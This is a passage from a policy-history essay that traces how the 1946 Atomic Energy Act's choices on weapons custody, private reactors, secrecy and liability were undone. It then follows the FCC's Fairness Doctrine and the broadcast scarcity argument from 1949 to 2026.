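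The Act allowed international arrangements to override it, but only if they were made after it became law and were approved by the Senate, as treaties, or by Congress as a whole. The wartime agreements met neither condition. McMahon told Churchill in 1952 that there would have been no McMahon Act if the senators had seen the Quebec Agreement. He may have been polite to a guest, and his claim can't be tested, but Congress shut out its closest partner without knowing what the president had promised, and Britain went on to build its own bomb.

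### What Congress expected to last

Congress set no end date for government ownership of fissionable material and production plants, and no condition that would end it. It also treated secrecy as lasting protection, though not every supporter of the bill agreed. Representative Helen Gahagan Douglas of California, who sponsored the bill in the House, argued that the American lead in weapons could only be temporary, but that an open system might preserve the lead in research.

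Congress also passed the law in the hope that international control would follow. The United States, Britain and Canada had agreed in November 1945 to approach the Soviet Union about such control, according to the Department of Energy. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, an American plan of March 1946, proposed an international authority and warned that nations would need considerable time to adopt the plan and more to put it into operation. Negotiations later collapsed. Congress had meant the ban on exchange to be transitional, lasting until safeguards existed, but it now had no foreseeable end. By contrast, the Federal Radio Commission's temporary powers in 1927 would have expired if Congress had done nothing.

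Congress left civilian uses much more open. It stated that their effects on society "cannot now be determined" and that any legislation would "necessarily be subject to revision from time to time". This is close to the dilemma that Collingridge described in 1980. Congress made some provision for it by requiring the commission to report twice a year and recommend new laws when it thought them necessary. But the Act had no sunset clause and did not oblige Congress to act on the reports. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* rewrote the text eight years later, formally as an amendment.

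The Act's main choices were these. Undoing one required a new law unless the list gives another way.

1. A commission of full-time civilians runs both military and peaceful atomic energy.
2. The same commission promotes the technology and sets its safety standards.
3. The government owns all fissionable material.
4. The government owns the plants that produce it in quantity, although companies may operate them under contract.
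5. Companies need a licence to use atomic energy and cannot get one for a reactor that produces fissionable material.
6. Inventors cannot hold patents on weapons or on producing fissionable material, and must share inventions essential to peaceful uses for a fee.
7. Nuclear information is secret wherever it comes from. The commission can release particular items.
8. The United States does not exchange nuclear information with other countries, including allies. A later treaty could override this, and a joint resolution on safeguards could end the ban on industrial exchange.
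9. The armed forces advise the commission and do not hold the weapons. The president can order their delivery at any time.
10. A single joint committee oversees the commission and handles all atomic energy bills.

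## 1947–1979: Most of the 1946 nuclear settlement is replaced

Congress and successive presidents undid most of the choices of 1946 within about thirty years. Congress let private companies own reactors after eight years and let Britain receive weapons designs after twelve. The Atomic Energy Commission lasted twenty-eight years. Presidents moved the bombs to the armed forces without any change in the law. Secrecy and civilian production of warheads lasted longest.

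### Who held the bombs

The Commission took over a tiny arsenal in January 1947. The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993) lists 13 weapons for that year. None was assembled, which shocked Truman when he found out in April.

The armed forces soon asked for custody of the bombs. Officers argued that the people who would use them needed to handle them beforehand, and that a surprise attack would leave no time to transfer them. Norris Bradbury, who ran the Los Alamos laboratory, thought the weapons were too complicated for the military to maintain. In *The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2012) finds further motives for opposing the transfer in the journals of David Lilienthal, the Commission's first chairman. Lilienthal believed that the military was far too eager to use the bomb,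 and that a new agency had to establish its powers in its first years or lose them.

In July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, Secretary of Defense James Forrestal asked Truman to transfer custody of atomic bombs to the military. Truman had told him a few days earlier that he did not want some lieutenant colonel deciding when to drop one. Truman refused the request and announced that custody belonged with the civil authorities, but he told Forrestal privately that he might reconsider after the November election.

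The military was already doing most of the practical work. The Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978) describes a storage site with eleven Commission employees and about 500 military personnel, who inspected and maintained the weapons under the Commission's supervision. By 1950 this experience had refuted the argument that the military lacked the necessary skill.

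The nuclear core of the early bombs was a separate capsule, which allowed a compromise. In June 1950 Truman gave the armed forces 90 bombs without cores for training. After the Korean War began, he let them store others in Britain, on Guam and aboard aircraft carriers, while the Commission kept the cores in the United States, ready to be flown out in a crisis. On 6 April 1951, worried by a build-up of Chinese and Soviet forces near Korea, he ordered the transfer of nine complete weapons to the military, and they went to Guam. He had made the decision before he called in Gordon Dean, Lilienthal's successor. *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15*, written by a White House aide in 1961, includes a summary of the Commission's own account, in which Dean calls the transfer the "end of the Commission's civilian responsibility" over part of the war reserve. But Truman never gave the military more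 than those nine complete weapons, according to The President and the Bomb's *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*.

He did approve a principle that his successor could use. Under an agreement of September 1952, the armed forces would hold all weapons stored abroad and as many at home as they needed for "operational flexibility and military readiness", and the Commission would keep the rest. The agreement set no limit on how many weapons the armed forces could hold for these purposes.

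In 1953 Eisenhower transferred cores to match the bombs already overseas, and late in 1954 he approved a plan to spread weapons across bases at home and abroad. In 1955 he made an exception for weapons above 600 kilotons, about forty times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. These would stay in the Commission's custody even on military bases and ships. The Commission had to send civilians to guard them, which proved impractical at sea, so in 1956 it began appointing the commanding officers of the bases and ships as its representatives. An officer could then hold a hydrogen bomb for the Commission while also commanding the unit assigned to drop it. Eisenhower ended this arrangement in February 1959 and gave the armed forces full custody of every weapon at their bases.

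| Year | Weapons in the stockpile | Share held by the armed forces |
|---|---|---|
| 1948 | about 50 | none |
| 1951 | 438 | 2% (nine weapons) |
| 1954 | 1,630 | 10% |
| 1955 | 2,280 | 34% |
| 1957 | 5,828 | 39% |
| 1958 | 7,402 | 54% |
| 1959 | 12,305 | 68% |
| 1961 | 22,229 | more than 90% |
| 1966 | about 30,000 | about 94% |
| 1967 | 31,255 | all |

The Department of Defense gives a higher share for 1959, about 82 percent, possibly because it counted weapons that Eisenhower had authorised for transfer but the Commission had not yet delivered. The American stockpile peaked in 1967, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Atomic Boom and Bust* (2010).

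Civilian custody of finished weapons ended to save money. By 1966 the Commission had only about 1,800 left, all at eight military storage sites. Its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, saw no practical purpose in keeping them and calculated that handing them over to the Defense Department would cut 36 jobs and save $293,000 a year. President Johnson ordered the transfer in February 1967, and the Commission and the Defense Department signed the agreement in March.

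All these transfers relied on the president's power under the 1946 Act to order delivery, which Congress kept in 1954 with little change. Opponents therefore never had a bill to block. Wellerstein emphasises that civilian custody was abandoned through many small decisions rather than a single one. He attributes them to the growing Soviet threat, to later commissioners who fought less hard than Lilienthal, and to new weapons with sealed cores that nobody could store separately. He adds that designers could have kept the cores separable if civilian custody had still been a priority, so the sealed cores were partly a result of the policy.

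### From custody to command

In the debates of 1946 and 1948, "civilian control" of atomic bombs largely meant that civilians held the weapons. As the armed forces took possession of them, officials increasingly used the phrase to mean that only the president could order their use.

Congress had not written that rule into the Act. It grew out of Truman's insistence and NSC-30, a policy paper of September 1948. NSC-30 told the armed forces to be ready to use atomic weapons but left the decision to the president, and deliberately did not say when a president should use them. The 1952 agreement then treated use and custody separately, so a president could give up custody and still claim to have preserved civilian control. In an interview with the American Institute of Physics, Wellerstein argues that the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki left Truman with a deep aversion to atomic weapons, and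 that his insistence on presidential control set precedents for later policy.

Presidents sometimes delegated part of the decision to use nuclear weapons. In 1956 Eisenhower gave advance permission to use them in the air defence of the United States, and in 1957 he gave field commanders similar permission for some other emergencies.

By 1960 allied air forces in Europe kept aircraft on fifteen-minute alert with American nuclear weapons aboard, guarded by an American custodian. Chet Holifield, the acting chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, was willing to call this American custody while an aircraft was on the ground. But he said the United States lost possession of the weapon once the aircraft took off, and that the president had no authority to allow that before an attack. The Defense and State departments disagreed. During the 1960s the government began fitting weapons in Europe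 with locks that prevented their use without a code from higher authority, so control depended less on who was guarding them.

The armed forces still hold the weapons, and only the president can authorise their use. People still call this civilian control, but to Lilienthal the term also meant civilian custody of the weapons.

### Private reactors, then private fuel

Congress opened atomic energy to private business with a new law. In December 1951 a reactor in Idaho had produced a token amount of electricity. Two years later Eisenhower told the United Nations that peaceful atomic power was no longer a dream. In February 1954 he asked Congress to let private firms take part and to allow more exchange with other countries.

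The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* let companies own reactors under licence and gave them more access to technical information. The government still owned the fuel and leased it to them. Some senators feared that private utilities would take over a technology that taxpayers had paid for, and they held up the bill with a long filibuster in July. They failed to save the government's monopoly on owning reactors, but they won concessions, including a rule that owners of important patents on peaceful uses of nuclear energy had to license them to others. The rule covered only patents applied for in the next five years, but Congress extended that period several times before letting it run out in 1979.

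The rest of the state monopoly ended more quietly. The Department of Energy historian Alice Buck (1983), in *A History of the Atomic Energy Commission*, writes that the growing industry at first relied on government help. In December 1963 a New Jersey utility announced that it would build a reactor because it expected the plant to compete with fossil fuel without a subsidy. In August 1964 Johnson signed a law allowing private ownership of nuclear fuel, and from mid-1973 fuel for power reactors had to be privately owned. The government continued to enrich the uranium until it privatised that business in 1998.

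The nuclear monopoly had few of the supports that had protected commercial radio. No company lost its business when Congress ended the monopoly, and several wanted to enter the field. The Joint Committee controlled atomic energy bills, which made the change easier once its members supported it. Congress had also expected since 1946 to revise the rules for civilian uses.

### Britain regains access

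Congress relaxed the 1946 ban on sharing industrial information even though the international safeguards that were supposed to end it were never set up. The 1954 Act allowed cooperation on peaceful uses and let the government give allies limited military information, such as what they needed to train their forces and plan their defence. It still barred the government from giving them weapons designs.

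Britain tested its first atomic bomb in October 1952 and hydrogen bombs in 1957. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, Eisenhower and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, agreed to seek closer nuclear cooperation. In July 1958 Congress allowed the exchange of weapons designs and nuclear materials with allies that had already made "substantial progress" in developing atomic weapons, a condition only Britain met. The United States and Britain signed a Mutual Defence Agreement the day after Eisenhower signed the law.

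The ban had therefore delayed Britain without stopping it, and Congress reversed the ban when there was little left to protect from Britain. The agreement that replaced it has lasted much longer. Its provisions on transferring materials and equipment had an end date, which the governments kept extending until they removed it in 2024.

### One agency becomes two

The Commission's double role as promoter and safety regulator mattered less while the government owned all the reactors. After 1954, the Commission had to encourage private companies to build plants and also decide whether those plants were safe enough. The NRC, which later took over safety regulation, says in *Our History* that the Commission tried to protect the public without imposing requirements heavy enough to inhibit the industry's growth.

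Critics in the 1960s thought the Atomic Energy Commission had been too lenient about radiation limits, reactor safety and the location of plants. The Commission separated its regulatory staff from its other operations in 1961 and moved them to a different building in 1963, but the same commissioners remained in charge of both. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the Commission's procedures for considering environmental harm were inadequate. Orders for nuclear plants were also growing rapidly, and the oil crisis of 1973 made Congress want an agency that could develop other sources of energy too.

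Supporters and opponents of nuclear power both came to favour splitting up the Commission, and the Energy Reorganization Act of October 1974 abolished it. From January 1975 the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licensed civilian reactors and supervised their safety, while the Energy Research and Development Administration took over research and the production of nuclear weapons. Congress moved the Administration's work into the Department of Energy in 1977.

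In January 1977 the House stripped the Joint Committee, which critics saw as too close to the industry, of its power over legislation, and Congress abolished it later that year. Nuclear bills then went to several committees, none of which had as much control over nuclear policy as the Joint Committee had held.

Other agencies continued much of the Commission's work. Civilian contractors still design and produce American warheads in laboratories and factories they run for the Department of Energy. Los Alamos has designed weapons under the Army, the Commission and both of the agencies that followed. The NRC still licenses reactors. Congress abolished the Commission without giving its main tasks to the armed forces or leaving safety to the industry.

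### The secrecy rule goes to court

The legal definition of Restricted Data has changed little since 1946, but officials now release far more of the information it covers. By 1955 the Commission had declassified most of its literature on reactor technology, and a private industry could hardly have developed without access to it.

The 1954 Act also created a confusingly named category, Formerly Restricted Data, which mostly covers the military use of weapons, such as how many there are and where the armed forces keep them. The information is no longer Restricted Data, but it remains classified, and the energy and defence departments must normally both agree to release it. Federation of American Scientists' *Pentagon Blocks Declassification of 2018 Nuclear Stockpile* reports that the Pentagon refused to publish the size of that year's stockpile, although the Department of Energy did not object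 and the government had published the figure for 2009. Unredacted's *7,00 Warheads in NATO’s Forces* (2015) explains that anyone can petition for a release, but predicts that the details of old deployments in Europe will stay secret indefinitely, although the Secretary of Defense announced in 1966 that the number of warheads there was approaching 7,000.

The rule faced its most serious test in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article by the journalist Howard Morland on the basic principle of the hydrogen bomb. Morland had worked it out from unclassified material and interviews. The government argued that the information was Restricted Data even though he had never had access to secret documents. In March a federal judge, Robert Warren, issued a preliminary injunction against publication. American courts hardly ever stop the press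 from publishing, but Warren thought the risk of helping another country build a hydrogen bomb justified the injunction.

The magazine appealed. In September, before the appeals court ruled, a newspaper in Madison published a letter by another amateur researcher, Charles Hansen, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* printed the article in its November issue.

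The case ended without a higher court ruling on whether the government may classify what a private citizen works out independently, so the rule's long life is poor evidence that it would survive a full constitutional challenge. The case also showed that an injunction can achieve little once several people are able to reach the same answer. Yet Congress left the definition unchanged, and officials could still threaten to sue other authors.

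### A ten-year limit that now runs to 2065

A temporary measure from this period has outlasted most of the permanent ones. After Congress allowed private reactors, companies worried that a single accident could bankrupt them. A 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory study estimated that a severe accident might kill 3,400 people and cause up to $7 billion in property damage. Insurers together would cover only $60 million for each plant.

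The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators of large reactors to buy the available insurance, promised up to $500 million more from the government, and limited total liability to the sum of the two. An injured person might therefore get only part of what a court would otherwise have awarded. Congress wrote the Act to cover plants licensed over the next ten years, expecting that insurers would learn more about the risks and offer better cover.

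Congress extended the Act by another ten years in 1965 and has renewed it repeatedly since. The Supreme Court upheld the limit in 1978. The longest renewal, in March 2024, extended the Act by forty years, to the end of 2065.

Congress also used the renewals to change the terms. In 1975 it began replacing the government's promise with an industry pool, to which every reactor operator must contribute after a serious accident at any plant. That pool and the operators' own insurance now provide about $16 billion. Liability is still limited, but taxpayers no longer directly guarantee the first $500 million, as they did in 1957.

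The sunset clause made Congress reconsider the Act at intervals, but that was not enough to end it. Expiry would have had a limited effect, because plants licensed while the Act was in force keep their coverage. Congress let it lapse for new commercial reactors from the end of 2003 until August 2005, which changed little because nobody was licensing any. Anyone hoping to build a plant still had a strong reason to lobby for renewal, while the people who might one day receive too little compensation did not know who they were.

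### The fate of each choice

| Choice | How long it lasted | Layer that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians keep the weapons | Under 5 years for the first complete bombs, 20 for the last | Practice, by presidential order |
| Companies may not own power reactors | 8 years, to 1954 | Text |
| The government owns all nuclear fuel | 18 years, to 1964 | Text |
| No patents on producing fissionable material | 8 years, to 1954; the ban for weapons remains | Text |
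| No exchange of weapons designs with allies | 12 years, to 1958 for Britain | Text |
| One civilian commission both promotes and regulates atomic energy | 28 years, to 1975 | Text and institution |
| One joint committee handles all atomic energy bills | 31 years, to 1977 | Institution |
| Civilian control of nuclear weapons | 80 years so far | Interpretation: it now means the president's authority over use |
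| Civilians design and produce warheads | 80 years so far | Institution |
| Civilians license private nuclear activities | 80 years so far; reactors since 1954 | Institution |
| Nuclear information is secret from the start | 80 years so far | Practice: officials release far more |
| Limited liability for accidents, added in 1957 | 69 years so far | Text: Congress has changed who pays and raised the limit |

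## 1949–1987: The Fairness Doctrine is adopted, upheld and repealed

The Fairness Doctrine required broadcasters to cover controversial public issues and to let their audiences hear contrasting views. The FCC derived it from the public-interest standard in 1949, and Congress never enacted it. In 1987 the FCC reinterpreted the same standard and dropped the doctrine, two months after majorities in both chambers of Congress had voted to keep it.

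### From a ban on editorials to a duty of fairness

The FCC's earlier rule was stricter than the Fairness Doctrine. In its 1941 Mayflower decision, about a station that had broadcast its owners' political opinions, the FCC held that a broadcaster could not be an advocate. It reasoned that frequencies were limited and that a licensee who used one to promote his own causes was not serving the public. Stations took this as a ban on editorials.

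After the war, broadcasters pressed the FCC to repeal its ban on station editorials, and in 1948 it heard 49 witnesses. *The Strange Life and Death of the Fairness Doctrine* (Pickard, 2018) shows that most of the public testimony favoured the ban. Trade unions and civil rights groups feared that without it, listeners would hear mainly the opinions of large companies. Justin Miller, the president of the National Association of Broadcasters, argued that the First Amendment forbade any government control of programmes.

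In 1949 the commission let stations editorialise but required them to give other views a fair hearing. Frieda Hennock, the only dissenter, thought it foolhardy to allow editorials when the FCC had no real way to enforce impartiality. Miller called the decision the greatest victory for free expression in America since the trial of the printer John Peter Zenger in the 1730s. The Fairness Doctrine therefore began as a concession to the reformers, who had lost the argument over editorials. Their successors defended it in the 1980s, when broadcasters wanted it repealed.

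### What stations had to do

The Fairness Doctrine required stations to give a reasonable share of their airtime to controversial issues of public importance and to offer a reasonable opportunity for contrasting views on them. If nobody would sponsor the other side, the station had to carry it free, and if no opponent came forward, the station had to find one. The separate rule on equal opportunities for candidates, which Congress enacted in 1927, covered only appearances by the candidates themselves.

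Enforcement depended on complaints from the public. Judge Robert Bork summarised the FCC's practice in *Telecommunications Research and Action Center v. Federal Communications Commission* (1986), a ruling by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court. The FCC asked only whether a station had acted reasonably and in good faith. A station could present opposing views in separate programmes, choose the speakers and give the sides unequal time. The FCC hardly ever questioned which issues a station had covered.

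A complaint from Syracuse, New York, eventually led to the end of the doctrine. In the summer of 1982, the television station WTVH ran advertisements calling the Nine Mile II nuclear power plant a "sound investment for New York". The Syracuse Peace Council complained that viewers had not heard the opposing case. In 1984 the FCC agreed and gave the station's owner, Meredith Corporation, twenty days to explain how it would remedy this. Meredith asked the commission to reconsider, arguing that the doctrine was unconstitutional.

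Penalties ranged from an order to broadcast the missing views to the loss of a licence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Fairness Doctrine*. Pickard reports that the conservative preacher Carl McIntire, who lost his licence in 1973, was apparently the only broadcaster to lose one directly because of fairness violations.

In 1967 the FCC added two rules that were more specific. If someone attacked a person's honesty or character during a discussion of a public issue, the station had a week to send that person a script or tape and offer time to reply. If a station endorsed a candidate in an editorial, it had 24 hours to offer the other candidates time to reply. Under both rules, the station could not choose the speaker.

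### One sentence from 1959

In 1959 Congress exempted news programmes from the rule on equal opportunities for candidates in section 315 of the Communications Act. Some senators worried that stations would read the exemption as permission to be one-sided, so Congress added that the exemption did not relieve broadcasters of the obligation "imposed upon them under this Act" to serve the public interest and allow discussion of conflicting views.

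Lawyers later disagreed about whether this sentence had turned the doctrine into law, which only Congress could remove, or had merely left the FCC's policy alone. The legislative record supports both readings. Senator William Proxmire had proposed a positive statement of the doctrine, and negotiators from the two chambers weakened it to language that only approved of the doctrine. But one member told colleagues that the provision was a way to make sure the FCC would interpret the matter correctly.

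The disagreement had little practical effect while the FCC wanted to keep the doctrine.

### Red Lion

On 27 November 1964 a small Pennsylvania station, WGCB, carried a fifteen-minute talk in which the Reverend Billy James Hargis attacked Fred Cook, the author of a critical book about Barry Goldwater, that year's Republican presidential candidate. Hargis said that a newspaper had fired Cook for making false charges against city officials and that Cook had then worked for a publication with Communist ties. Cook asked for free time to reply, and the station refused. The FCC ordered it to give him the time whether or not he would pay.

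The station's owner, the Red Lion Broadcasting Company, went to court. Other broadcasters challenged the 1967 rules and won in a different appeals court. In *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the FCC in both cases.

Justice Byron White's opinion built on *National Broadcasting Co. v. United States*, the 1943 network case. If a hundred people want licences and there are only ten frequencies, White wrote, the government has to turn ninety away, so nobody can have a constitutional right to a licence. Licence holders therefore have no stronger First Amendment claim than the people who were refused. Since the government could have made everyone share each frequency by the hour or the week, he reasoned, it could take the milder step of requiring a licensee to act as a proxy for the community and carry views that would otherwise go unheard. White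 concluded that the right of viewers and listeners was "paramount", above that of the broadcasters.

The broadcasters raised two objections that would matter later. One was that new technology had ended the shortage of frequencies. White answered that demand had grown along with supply, and that in the largest cities the main television band was almost full. Even where a new station could find room, he added, existing stations had audiences with settled habits, network contracts and long experience because they had received licences first. This advantage resembles the increasing returns that Arthur described in markets, and White treated it as a reason to continue regulation.

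They also argued that stations would avoid controversy if they had to give away airtime after every attack or editorial. White called this danger speculative, relying on the FCC's assurance that it had not happened. If experience showed that the rules reduced coverage, he wrote, there would be "time enough to reconsider the constitutional implications". The constitutional ruling therefore depended partly on a factual judgment by the agency defending the rules.

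### Tornillo

Five years later, in *Miami Herald Publishing Co. v. Tornillo* (1974), the Court unanimously struck down a similar duty for newspapers. A Florida law gave political candidates a right to reply when a newspaper attacked them. The justices held that the state could not interfere with editors' judgment about what to print, whether fair or unfair. They also expected editors who had to print replies to avoid controversy because it was safer.

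The Court had dismissed that same prediction as speculative when broadcasters made it. One possible distinction between the two cases is that a broadcaster needs a government licence and a newspaper owner does not, but this did not convince Bork. He wrote in 1986 that scarcity could not explain why the Constitution tolerated for broadcasting what it forbade for newspapers, because newsprint, ink and delivery trucks are scarce too.

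### Who used the doctrine

Officials of both parties saw that they could use the doctrine for political advantage. *Back to Muzak?* (Gattuso 2007), a paper from the conservative Heritage Foundation, quotes Bill Ruder, a Democratic campaign consultant who served in the Kennedy administration. Ruder described a "massive strategy" to "challenge and harass right-wing broadcasters" with fairness complaints, hoping the expense would make them give up. President Nixon also tried to turn the doctrine to his advantage, according to Pickard. Gattuso quotes Nixon predicting "damnable, damnable problems" for the *Washington Post* over its Watergate coverage and mentioning that the newspaper had a television station. That remark is better evidence of the power that comes with licensing than of abuse of the fairness doctrine.

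Ruder's account shows what the campaign intended, but not how many stations dropped programmes as a result. The FCC's later evidence of this came largely from people who wanted the doctrine to end. One radio station in southern California said it had abandoned a series on religious cults, after spending money on it, because of the likely cost of defending against a complaint. The National Rifle Association and a packaging trade group reported that stations had refused their advertisements about ballot measures. These examples are plausible because the FCC received far fewer complaints about issues a station had ignored than about views it had left out, so it was safer for a station to avoid an issue than to cover it.

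Defenders of the doctrine could point to broadcasts that probably would not have aired without it. In 1967 the FCC decided that cigarette advertisements presented one side of a controversial issue, so stations that carried them had to give free time to warnings about smoking. Other campaigners got stations to air some replies to energy companies' advertisements. The consumer advocate Nader wrote in *Passing of the Fairness Doctrine* that complaints had led to agreements between stations and citizens' groups that improved local programmes. Phyllis Schlafly, the conservative who led the campaign against the Equal Rights Amendment, also supported the doctrine. She told the FCC that without it her side would not have received even the "measly five percent" of coverage it got.

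The doctrine may well have widened debate on some issues and suppressed it on others. When the FCC had to decide whether to keep the doctrine, nobody had measured which effect was larger.

### Six steps to repeal

Mark Fowler, President Reagan's appointee as FCC chair, opposed content regulation and once compared a television to a toaster with pictures. The U.S. Supreme Court noted his criticism in *FCC v. League of Women Voters of California* (1984), which struck down a ban on editorials by public stations that received federal grants. In footnote 11, the justices acknowledged the argument that cable and satellite television had made the scarcity rationale obsolete, but they were not prepared to reconsider it without "some signal from Congress or the FCC" that technology had advanced far enough. In footnote 12, they added that they would have to reconsider *Red Lion* if the commission showed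 that the fairness doctrine reduced speech.

**The FCC rejects the doctrine but keeps enforcing it.** After an inquiry in which more than a hundred parties filed formal comments, the FCC's *Fairness Report* (1985) concluded that the doctrine no longer served the public interest, because audiences now had many sources of information and the rule discouraged stations from covering controversy. The FCC thereby withdrew the assurance on which White had relied. It kept enforcing the doctrine, however, because bills on the subject were before Congress and the commission was unsure whether the 1959 sentence had made the doctrine law.

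**A court finds that the doctrine is optional.** Teletext sent pages of text to television screens in the gaps between pictures, and the FCC had exempted it from the doctrine. In September 1986 the D.C. Circuit upheld the exemption in an opinion by Bork, joined by Antonin Scalia. The 1959 sentence described the obligation as one imposed "under" the Act. Bork reasoned that Congress would have written "by" the Act if it had meant to create a binding duty, so the sentence allowed the FCC to have a Fairness Doctrine but did not require it to keep one. The third judge would have applied the doctrine to teletext. Bork thought the scarcity rationale was unsound but followed it because *Red Lion* bound him.

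Commissioner Quello explained in *Statement of Commissioner James H. Quello* that his belief that the doctrine was statutory had always tempered his judgment of it.

The FCC had twice declined to rule on Meredith's claim that the doctrine was unconstitutional, saying the question was for Congress and the courts. In *Meredith Corporation v. FCC* (1987), the D.C. Circuit sent the case back to the commission. The court held that an agency may not strike down an act of Congress, but that the doctrine was the FCC's own policy, so the FCC could not ignore a constitutional objection to it. The commission could avoid the constitutional question only by deciding that enforcing the doctrine was contrary to the public interest.

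**Congress votes and Reagan vetoes.** Congress then tried to write the doctrine into the Communications Act so that the commission could not repeal it. The Senate passed the bill in April 1987 by 59 votes to 31 (Voteview, *100th Congress > Senate > Vote 75*, 1987). The House passed it on 3 June by 302 to 102 (Voteview, 1987), with support from conservatives such as Newt Gingrich. Reagan vetoed it on 19 June. His *Message to the Senate Returning Without Approval the Fairness in Broadcasting Bill* (1987) quoted *Tornillo*, cited the FCC's findings and called the bill unconstitutional. The House majority was large enough to override him, but the Senate's was one vote short of two thirds of those who voted, and Congress did not override the veto.

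**The FCC stops enforcing the doctrine.** In August 1987 the commission returned to the five-year-old Syracuse complaint and ruled for Meredith. It held that the doctrine violated the First Amendment, even under the lenient test in *Red Lion*, and did not serve the public interest. The peace council appealed. In *Syracuse Peace Council v. Federal Communications Commission* (1989), the D.C. Circuit affirmed the decision on the public-interest ground alone. Judge Stephen Williams wrote that weighing the good and bad effects of such a policy was the commission's job, and that judges owed its predictions great deference. The court therefore did not decide whether the doctrine was constitutional. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 1990.

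### The remnants

The rules on personal attacks and political editorials stayed in force. Broadcasters petitioned against them in August 1987, within weeks of the Syracuse decision, and waited more than a decade. In June 1998 the commissioners tied on whether to keep the rules. The *Joint Statement of Commissioners Powell and Furchtgott-Roth* (1998) objected that the rules' legal basis had disappeared with the doctrine. The commissioners on the other side thought the rules still served the public by giving people access to the airwaves in particular circumstances. In October 2000 the D.C. Circuit ordered the FCC to repeal both rules.

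The doctrine remained in the federal rulebook, without effect, until August 2011, when the FCC deleted it along with more than eighty other media rules. The 1959 sentence is still in section 315.

### Radio after 1987

The repeal made it possible to test the claim that the doctrine had discouraged discussion. Talk radio, most of it conservative, grew quickly in the following years. Pickard thinks the repeal and this growth are probably connected, and reports that many scholars and commentators credit the repeal for the growth.

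The growth fits the FCC's view that the rule had held back controversial programmes, but timing alone does not show how much of the growth repeal caused. The rise in talk programmes also does not show whether any station's listeners heard more than one side, which was the doctrine's second aim. In 1989, the D.C. Circuit expected that experience without the doctrine would not end the dispute, because the doctrine's effects would be as hard to measure as before.

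The new programmes changed the politics of the doctrine. A bill to restore it stalled in 1991 after President George H. W. Bush threatened a veto. When Democrats tried again under President Clinton, the host Rush Limbaugh campaigned against the proposed "Hush Rush" law, and conservatives who had once relied on the doctrine now opposed it. In 2007 the House voted 309 to 115 to bar the FCC from spending money to enforce the doctrine, which the agency had abandoned twenty years earlier.

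### How a 38-year rule fell without a new law

The Fairness Doctrine was the commission's interpretation of the public-interest standard, so the votes of three or four commissioners were enough to adopt it and later to repeal it. Hacker calls this kind of change, in which a law is reinterpreted rather than amended, conversion, and would predict it for a vague statute that is hard to amend. Judges deferred to the commission when they upheld the repeal in 1989, much as they had when they upheld the doctrine in 1969.

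The points at which a bill can be blocked worked against the Fairness Doctrine, even though it was the older rule. Once the FCC had announced that it no longer believed in the doctrine, the doctrine's supporters needed a new law to keep it. They had large majorities in both chambers of Congress but could not enact one over the president's opposition.

The timing of the repeal depended more on Reagan's appointments and Bork's reading of one preposition than on new technology. Cable, satellites and additional stations did weaken the case for the doctrine, and they gave the FCC a respectable reason to act, which it relied on heavily. But members of Congress also knew about cable, and most of them voted to keep the rule.

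The rule on equal opportunities for candidates applied to the same stations as the Fairness Doctrine, rested on the same argument from scarcity and was open to the same objections. But Congress had written it into the statute as a command, so the FCC could not repeal it. It was still in force in June 2026, when *Comments to FCC Regarding Statutory Equal Opportunities Requirements*, from the ITIF, a Washington technology think tank, urged the commission to interpret it as narrowly as possible. If Congress had kept Proxmire's stronger wording in 1959, Meredith would probably have needed a court to strike down the Fairness Doctrine, which the Supreme Court had already upheld once.

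## 1987–2026: The scarcity argument and the public-interest standard survive their critics

When the FCC abandoned the Fairness Doctrine in 1987, it also rejected the argument behind it, announcing that scarcity no longer justified giving broadcasters weaker First Amendment protection than newspapers. The Supreme Court had invited such a statement in 1984 but never acted on the FCC's. *Red Lion* is still good law, and the FCC relied on it in 2026 when it warned broadcasters about their programmes.

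### The scarcity argument in four steps

The argument that the Court accepted in 1943 and 1969 goes like this:

1. Two stations on the same frequency in the same area drown each other out, so each frequency has room for only one.
2. More people want to broadcast than there are frequencies.
3. The government therefore has to choose who may broadcast, and technical rules alone cannot decide between qualified applicants.
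4. The winners hold something that the government has denied to everyone else, so it may require them to serve the public and may consider their programmes when it judges whether they do.

Hardly anyone disputes the first step of the scarcity argument, but Ronald Coase attacked the third in a 1959 article on the FCC. He pointed out that almost every resource is scarce, in that people would use more of it if it were free, and that markets normally allocate resources such as land and steel by price. Frequencies had too many applicants partly because the government gave them away. Coase blamed the chaos of 1926 on the lack of enforceable rights to a frequency, which a court or a sale could have supplied. When he presented the idea to the FCC, a commissioner asked whether it was a joke. Congress authorised auctions of frequencies in 1993, mainly for mobile telephones, and extended them to most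 new commercial broadcasting licences in 1997.

In 1943 the Court asked how the commission could choose between two qualified applicants if it considered only technical matters. Auctions are one answer, and ITIF adds that the FCC has also used lotteries and has opened some bands to anyone whose equipment follows technical rules. So the government does not need to look at programmes to allocate frequencies. This argument is weaker against the fourth step, because a government that sells a licence can still attach conditions to it.

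Critics also point to the growing number of outlets. Justice White answered in *Red Lion* that demand for frequencies had grown too, which may still be true of television channels. But he also worried that audiences would hear too few views, and they now have cable, websites and podcasts. ITIF adds that a typical American in 1791 could read only one or two newspapers, and Congress did not take this as a reason to guarantee candidates space in them.

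The FCC's current defence depends less on the number of outlets. In a public notice of 28 May 2026, the FCC (2026) reasoned that a licence lets one person use a channel and excludes all other speakers from it, so the government is "picking a winner and a loser". A newspaper or streaming service needs no such licence. Broadcasters also get their channels free, although similar frequencies sell for billions of dollars, and in return they accept a duty to serve their communities.

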